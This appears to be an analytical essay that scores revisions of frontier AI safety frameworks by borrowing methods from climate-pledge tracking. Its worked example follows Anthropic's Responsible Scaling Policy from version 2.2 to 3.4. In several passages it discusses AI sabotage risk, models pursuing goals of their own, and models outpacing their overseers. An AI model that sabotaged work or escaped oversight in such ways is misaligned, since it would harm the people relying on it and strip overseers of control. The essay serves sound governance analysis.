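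Independent audits could provide better evidence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that six companies agreed in September 2026 to a plan for audits and internal controls. They have since promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A scorer can check whether the companies meet that deadline, but will learn about their practices only if the auditors publish enough of their findings.

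### Grades and changes of method

Graded scales such as E3G's suit AI frameworks because most of the promises in these frameworks have no number. A scale can distinguish between a developer that doesn't mention external testing, one that says it "may" arrange it, one that says it "will", and one that says it will do so by a stated date or before every release. Zhu calls a move down such a scale "modal drift". In one example, a developer first promised that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) would update its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe), but later said only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

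The scale needs a grade for weakened promises, which E3G's scale lacks. Scorers also have to avoid counting one edit several times. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered xAI's score on three criteria after the company weakened its commitment on external red-teaming. This is reasonable when assessing the whole framework, since the commitment mattered to all three criteria. But someone who saw only the scores might think xAI had weakened three promises.

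Averages and rankings are even less reliable for judging a revision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine companies grades from B- to F for their safety frameworks. The grades average about 1.2 on the institute's scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. If the institute stopped grading one of the two companies with an F, the average would rise to 1.4 without any company changing its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the overall index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can also lose a place just because another improves.

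The practice of reporting scores under both the old and new methods when the method changes is easy to apply to AI safety frameworks. Suppose a scorer gives a framework 5 points out of 10, then adds a one-point criterion about risks from the company's internal use of its models, on which the framework scores zero. The result falls from 50% to 45% though the framework's text hasn't changed. The scorer can publish both figures and then apply the new criterion to every earlier version. This takes less work than rerunning a climate model because the earlier versions are archived and only need to be reread.

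### Thresholds in common terms

Restating old and new pledges in the same terms works only partly for AI frameworks. They have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, but scorers can answer the same questions about each framework's thresholds. The table does this for three thresholds that METR quotes, all on biological and chemical weapons.

| Framework | Who receives help | What the model helps with | Compared with |
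|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, first level | People or groups with low to medium resources | Causing additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, first outcome | People with low or moderate skills | Spreading known weapons of medium impact | Other ways to do the same, because the model must "uniquely" enable it |

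The last column resembles the choice between a fixed base year and a business-as-usual baseline. Suppose another company releases a free model that gives novices the same dangerous help. OpenAI's comparison stays fixed at 2021. On a literal reading of Meta's text, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables the attack and might fall below the threshold, though it is just as dangerous. A developer could therefore weaken its threshold by switching from a fixed comparison to a moving one, without changing the rest of the sentence.

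Scorers can usually say which of two thresholds is stricter if they differ in only one column. If a new version covers less skilled attackers but only more destructive weapons, scorers need to judge which change matters more. This is a bigger problem when comparing frameworks from different developers than when comparing two versions from the same developer, which tend to have a similar structure.

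New York's law provides part of a common unit. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. But this definition covers only severity, so developers would also have to state the probability they accept. They would need to specify whether that probability is per model or per year, because a developer that accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from each model would accept about 0.2% a year if it released two models a year and about 1% if it released ten.

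The European code requires developers to estimate both the probability and severity of a risk, but lets them use words such as "moderate". This is understandable, since nobody can yet measure such risks precisely, and made-up percentages would look comparable when they aren't.

### External benchmarks and world totals

The Seoul commitments are a limited external benchmark. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's December 2025 comparison found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, although all four had agreed to this in Seoul. Cohere's framework also had no conditions for halting deployment. A scorer can judge later versions against the same benchmark, since the Seoul text does not change.

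That shows whether a promise exists, but not whether it is enough. Climate trackers can compare a pledge with an emissions path because governments agreed on a temperature goal. There is no agreed limit on AI risk, and under the European code, developers define and justify the risk they consider acceptable. Best practice among developers could be another benchmark, but there are so few developers that one or two may set it. If the strongest framework became weaker, the others would look better.

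Adding pledges up into one world figure does not work for AI safety frameworks. Climate trackers can do this because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. AI risks don't add up this way. If eleven developers block requests for help with biological weapons and a twelfth releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use the twelfth developer's model. Even if the average framework were excellent, that average would be a poor measure of how well the world was protected.

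Researchers can still count how many frameworks got stronger and how many got weaker. But with twelve developers, each one changes the result by more than eight percentage points, so describing each change is more informative than the count. The count also leaves out companies that have no framework.

### More capable models and new evidence

A country that repeats its old emissions target still promises the same number of tonnes, but an unchanged AI safety framework can offer less protection over time because the models it covers become more capable.

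Suppose a developer promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities every six months. If some measure of the models' ability doubles every year, it grows by about 40% between tests. If it later starts doubling every three months, it grows fourfold between tests. The developer could then miss much larger changes while keeping to the same schedule.

Frameworks with thresholds tighten to some extent without being revised, because a model that crosses a threshold triggers safeguards that weaker models didn't need. This stops once a model has passed the highest threshold. To prevent this, the European code requires developers to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. A scorer should therefore record whether the text changed and, separately, whether the framework still has thresholds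 that the developer's best model hasn't crossed.

New evidence can also justify removing a rule. A developer might discover that a required test can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, or that a simpler safeguard blocks more attacks. Removing the old rule would shorten the text but could improve protection. Climate trackers deal with corrected inventories and unrealistic corporate targets, but they rarely see evidence that cutting emissions was the wrong thing to promise.

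A scorer should not assume that every deletion is backsliding. The scorer should first record what the developer removed, then check what evidence it gave and what replaced the rule. A developer makes a good case for the deletion if it publishes the failed test results and adopts a better test. Saying only that the science is evolving is not enough, though it may satisfy the Seoul clause.

### Revisions without a calendar

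Climate scorers know roughly when the next round of pledges is due, but AI developers tend to revise their frameworks in response to events. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after one of its models, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company had also introduced monitoring that required about 20% more computing.

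Changing a threshold just before a model would have crossed it deserves more suspicion than making the same change a year earlier. But the timing can't prove that the developer moved the threshold to avoid its own safeguards, because people also learn whether a threshold makes sense when a model gets close to it. Scorers should record how close the developer's models were to the old threshold at the time and publish this alongside the change.

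Frequent revisions can also hide a material change. A developer might make five small changes in a year that each look immaterial but together remove an important safeguard. SBTi's rule on corporate base years addresses this problem by adding up small changes before applying its 5% threshold. Scorers of AI frameworks have no percentage to use, but they can compare each version with both the previous one and the one in force a year earlier.

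### The dispute over the climate analogy

Several writers have drawn wider lessons for AI from climate policy. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) notes that governments began to act on climate in the 1990s, before the science was settled, yet needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. He wants them to start negotiating binding rules on AI now and have draft text ready if the risks become concrete. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on carbon trading to propose tradable permits for the computing power used to train the most advanced models, with random audits and escalating penalties.

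Others see Paris mainly as a warning. Harvard International Review credits self-set pledges with attracting more countries than the stricter Kyoto Protocol did, but says they also let governments promise little and rely on others to cut emissions. Wildeford similarly argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that AI companies can abandon a voluntary commitment at any time with few immediate consequences. Competition also tempts them to do so, because a company that cuts corners on safety may gain an advantage over one that doesn't.

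These are strong objections to copying the treaty, but they barely affect the scoring methods. A scorer can compare two versions of a text whether or not the author had to keep the old promise. A dated archive is more useful when companies can drop promises without penalty, because it preserves evidence of what they gave up. Wildeford argues that backsliding can lead to public outrage and government action, but only if people are paying attention. Harvard International Review adds that governments may hesitate to criticise one another's failures for fear of exposing their own. Both points are reasons to have outside scorers, though scorers can't make anyone impose a penalty.

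act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, argues that countries become more willing to cooperate on climate as the damage becomes visible. With artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), the advantage of racing ahead could be too large and the visible harm could come too late. If so, a treaty that relies on countries gradually raising their ambition would be a poor model. But the argument concerns whether countries and companies will cooperate, and scorers can work without their cooperation as long as they publish their frameworks.

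Perlo points out that only a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI. Tallies and statistical tests are less useful with so few participants, but texts can be compared just as well.

Climate experience is also a reason to score what developers do as well as what they write. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that many climate campaigners saw China as an obstacle because it refused binding targets for years. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. Scoring it only on its willingness to make promises would have missed this. An AI developer with a thin framework might likewise have good safeguards, but outsiders can't tell without published evidence.

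The most important objection for scoring concerns time. Wildeford warns that although industries usually learn from accidents, a sufficiently serious AI failure might leave no chance to correct the rules. Climate trackers can publish a poor grade and wait for a better pledge in the next round, but AI scorers need to publish within days of a revision, while the developer can still reconsider before its next release. If AI scorers used a five-year cycle starting with the first framework in 2023, they would not make their first comparison until 2028.

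## A worked example: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 February 2026, it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. Anthropic rewrote so much of the text that a line-by-line comparison would mark almost everything as changed, so a scorer has to compare the two versions requirement by requirement.

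### What each version requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the default and had to stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect its model weights from criminals, terrorists and similar groups, though not from states that targeted the company specifically. ASL-4 would add protection from state-level attackers, but Anthropic had not yet worked out what safeguards it would involve.

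A model needed stronger safeguards once it reached a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having reached it. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

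These instructions covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. By 2026 the more important commitment was that Anthropic had to specify the safeguards for each higher threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It mostly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations by itself.

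| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Equivalent interim measures, or withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 at the first threshold; ASL-4 expected at the second | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Same thresholds as chemical and biological weapons | Not included |
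| Cyberattacks | Ongoing assessment, without a threshold | Not included |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | Only the higher threshold |
| Sabotage by AI | Part of a safety case at the lower AI research threshold | A separate category |
| Security against state-level attackers | Required at the higher AI research threshold | Recommended to the industry |
| Preparing to pause | Written procedures and exercises | No requirement |
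| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when releasing a model | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Safety goals | Publish plans for tests and safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | The same, plus a full review of some Risk Reports |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals it will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

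### Weaker or stronger than the previous text

Version 3.0 is weaker than version 2.2 on holding back dangerous models and stronger on reporting. Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, called this its biggest change (quoted in Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Centre for the Governance of AI). Anthropic also dropped its promise to tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection.

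The change to the AI research thresholds is less obvious. Under version 2.2, a model reached the lower threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 keeps only the higher threshold, which a model reaches if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

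Anthropic's models were already close to the threshold when the company removed it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower threshold, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

The new sabotage category partly replaces the lower threshold. It applies once an AI system with access to sensitive assets could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. But Anthropic then has to report the level of risk, whereas previously it had to show that the risk was acceptable.

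Some commitments are clearly stronger in version 3.0. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust over time, which amounts to a non-regression clause. Risk Reports must cover the riskiest internal models as well as public ones. All staff with regular clearance can read the reports unredacted, while version 2.2 promised most staff only summaries. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

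Two smaller edits loosen the text. Anthropic used to promise to periodically publish information about possible breaches of the policy. It now says only that it "may" give public notice of confirmed breaches that involve a material safety risk. It also used to promise to publish each new version before the changes took effect, and can now publish it on the same day.

### New requirements beyond existing practice

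The new reporting goes beyond what Anthropic did before, but the company did not have to strengthen any safeguard when version 3.0 took effect. Its ASL-3 protections had already been in place for nine months.

Risk Reports build on a safeguards report from May 2025 and on the sabotage reports that Anthropic had promised for its most capable models. They add a regular schedule, coverage of all public models and an overall judgment of risk. Williams and Freund found that no other leading developer explained its decisions in as structured a way. They also note that California's law and the European code already call for broadly similar information, so the reports add more to what companies publish than to what the law requires.

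The external review requirement had no immediate effect. Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and the company has redacted the report so heavily that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its current models did not yet require a review, though it was already running trials.

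The Roadmap's goals vary in difficulty. Anthropic met two of them within five weeks. One was to launch research projects on unconventional security methods, which is much easier than making those methods work. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

Version 2.2 had stricter written requirements than version 3.0. It required Anthropic to protect model weights from state-level attackers, which would have gone far beyond the company's existing security. Version 3.0 removed this requirement, which had the most additionality and was one of the hardest to meet.

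California's law might make the promise to maintain ASL-3 binding, but Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A scorer would have to check whether the promise appears there too.

### Coverage and explanations

In version 3.0, Anthropic added sabotage to the risks the policy covers but dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Version 2.2 had no threshold for cyberattacks, but it required Anthropic to consult experts, run tests and document important results. Anthropic may have continued this work, but version 3.0 doesn't require it.

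Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals, but they suggest Anthropic may now think the risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz is more suspicious. In the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wonders whether Anthropic removed cyberattacks because its models would pass every test of that ability. He points out that OpenAI and Google still treat it as a core test.

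Anthropic explained its larger changes better. It gave reasons for abandoning the unilateral promise to pause, and an appendix explains that fixed lists of future safeguards proved too rigid. Its explanation for weakening the security requirement is incomplete. Its announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But version 3.0 moves SL4, one level lower, into the recommendations, and the quotation does not show that SL4 was unachievable.

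OpenAI made a similar cut to its coverage in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework tracked four risk categories, including persuasion. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) confirms that the company stopped evaluating persuasion specifically, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk. OpenAI also narrowed another category from chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats to biological and chemical ones.

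OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards to support this (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. The company could therefore still be managing the risk outside the framework.

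The climate rule on retained coverage would have required OpenAI to keep persuasion in the framework, whatever its reason for removing it. OpenAI passes the separate test of explaining the exclusion, but its explanation is only partial, because a ban on what customers may do with a model does not replace measuring what the model can do. The rule would not have applied to Anthropic on persuasion, because Anthropic had never covered it. Anthropic explained in version 2.2 that it did not yet understand the capability well enough. For radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic fails both the retained coverage rule and the explanation test.

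### Conditions and the appendix on competitors

A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. They also trace how the exception grew from the 2023 version, where it applied only in an "extreme emergency".

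In version 3.0, Anthropic commits unconditionally to its own plan and makes its strongest promises depend on other developers. An appendix sets out three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to catch up, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
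- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The table shows how the default changed for a highly capable model that Anthropic can't yet make safe enough.

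| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Hold back | Hold back |
| All relevant competitors are well protected | Hold back | Hold back until Anthropic matches them |
| A competitor is reckless | Hold back, or lower the requirements and say so | No promise to hold back |
| Nobody knows how safe competitors are | Hold back | No promise to hold back |

The last row may matter most. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. If Anthropic is uncertain about competitors, the stricter rule stays in force under version 2.2, but version 3.0 leaves the company with only its own plan.

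The appendix resembles a conditional climate pledge in some ways. Anthropic promises a basic set of measures and more under certain conditions, much as Zambia offers a larger emissions cut if it receives international support.

But the comparison fails in several places. Zambia's pledge puts both parts in the same unit, so anyone can calculate how much the condition adds, whereas Anthropic's appendix doesn't specify how much additional protection its conditions would bring. Donors and recipients can count climate finance, but much of the evidence about competitors' safeguards is secret. A single developer can also prevent the second condition from being met. If four competitors contain the risk and a fifth with an equally capable model doesn't, Anthropic has no duty under that scenario to match the other four.

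The first scenario has no real climate equivalent, since countries don't usually promise deeper cuts for as long as they are ahead of their rivals. The scenario reflects Anthropic's view that pausing alone could be harmful, because less careful developers would take the lead. A country that cuts emissions alone still reduces warming. If Anthropic is right, it has a reason to make a pause conditional that usually doesn't apply to emission cuts.

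### How visible the change was

Anthropic made the revision easy to notice but hard to check in detail. It published an announcement on the day the policy took effect, and it says in the introduction to version 3.0 that it has moved away from its earlier unilateral approach. Old versions remain available, as Tatlow recommends for corporate climate targets.

In both versions, Anthropic promises to record differences from the previous text in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0 only describes it as a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. The announcement doesn't use the word "pause" or mention that Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons or cyberattacks from the policy. Anthropic's archive has marked-up copies of several smaller revisions, but not of version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have listed the commitments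 it removed.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The later versions improve some results but do not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so even outside the appendix's scenarios, but this wording does not commit it to pausing.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review even if the usual conditions aren't met, and the reviewers need its approval. But Anthropic doesn't have to publish a review the Trust requests.

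Version 3.3 made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to reach in one way and harder in another. Previously, a model had to give significant help towards weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 are enough, but the model must be able to replace scarce, world-leading experts. Whether the new threshold is stricter overall depends on which change matters more.

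Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, changes the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 compared progress with the rate in 2018–2024. In version 3.4, one way to reach the threshold is for progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly to research, with automation as a plausible cause. If AI progressed by 10 points a year on some scale in 2018–2024, but by 15 points a year in its fastest period, the required pace would rise from 20 points a year to at least 30. Anthropic also added an alternative test, which is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The first test is probably looser than the one in version 3.0, but a model could reach the threshold through the second.

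This matters because the same threshold determines when Anthropic must commission an external review and when the first two competitor scenarios apply.

Version 3.4 also limits who must receive unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted copies to everyone else with regular clearance. That is weaker than version 3.0 but stronger than version 2.2, under which Anthropic promised most staff only summaries. However, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public report.

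| Test | Version 3.0 against 2.2 | Version 3.4 against 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Weaker on pausing and future security, stronger on reporting | The same, with stronger outside review |
| Beyond existing practice in February 2026 | Yes for reporting, no for safeguards | The same |
| Coverage | Sabotage added; radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks dropped | The same |
| Conditions | Existing safeguards unconditional, duty to delay conditional | The same |
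| Exclusions explained | Yes for the pause, no for the dropped risks | The same |
| Visibility | Prominent announcement, but no full list of changes | Later changes itemised, but still no list for version 3.0 |

To give the revision a single score, a scorer would have to decide how to weigh Risk Reports against a promise to pause. People who disagree about the revision mostly disagree about that weighting, so the separate results are more useful.

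### The case for the revision

Anthropic defends the revision mainly by arguing that the old conditions were wrong. It says that overall risk depends on several developers, and that a careful company that stops alone loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but US federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth.

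Anthropic also found the thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

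Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky also makes an argument about incentives. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could force a company to stop, its staff have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Risk Reports don't automatically block a release, so Anthropic should find it easier to be honest in them.

These arguments rely on the tests for conditions and explanations. They don't show that the new text is as strong as the old one. Anthropic largely presents the change as a correction of commitments it could not meet alone. The change has some features of a genuine correction, since Anthropic replaced vague future requirements with dated goals and regular reports.

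The timing makes Anthropic's explanation less convincing. In version 2.2, issued in May 2025, Anthropic still called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that staff had widely accessible discussions about something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. The explanation would be stronger if Anthropic had told the public about its doubts at the time.

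### The case against it

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of Zvi Mowshowitz's posts, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing in the 2023 version were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic benefited from this impression and did too little to correct it.

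Thomas, who supports the new version, accepts part of this criticism. He thinks the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much firmer than they were, and that he was among those who acted poorly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denies that the company has made a U-turn.

Mowshowitz objects that people now have little reason to rely on Anthropic's new promises, and that other developers will find it easier to abandon theirs. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once promised to, and he prefers an open change to a quiet breach on the day of a release. He relies on the direction test and on what people did because they believed the old text, which the other tests leave out. A scorer could add this by collecting the company's public statements about each commitment alongside the policy itself.

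In the second post, Mowshowitz criticises the new text on its merits. Anthropic itself decides whether it has made a strong argument, and nothing in the policy automatically stops a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still has to approve relevant deployment decisions, but doesn't have to apply the old standard of acceptable risk. Mowshowitz also notes that the appendix omits what he considers the most likely scenario, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. In that case, only Anthropic's own plan applies.

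He considers that plan too weak for automated AI research. The safeguards address theft, misuse and dangerous goals that a developer can already detect, but he thinks they don't address a model that rapidly becomes far more capable than its overseers.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI's assessment

Williams and Freund, who write for the centre but give their own views, were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They compare three options for a company that can't meet its commitments alone. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when necessary, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would have a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

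They expect the Roadmap and Risk Reports to make up for some of what Anthropic removed. But they think the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and note that it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on competitors, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

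Their more favourable view relies on the tests for conditions and additionality. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they stress that the old promise always had an exception. The first point is a forecast of the company's behaviour, much like a current-policies projection. It may be correct, but it doesn't change the direction of the revision, just as a forecast of Volvo's behaviour wouldn't change the direction of a revision to its climate target.

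Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep releasing models regardless of what safeguards are available, short of an obvious disaster. Outsiders can check this prediction, and he promises to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period to its own significant disadvantage.
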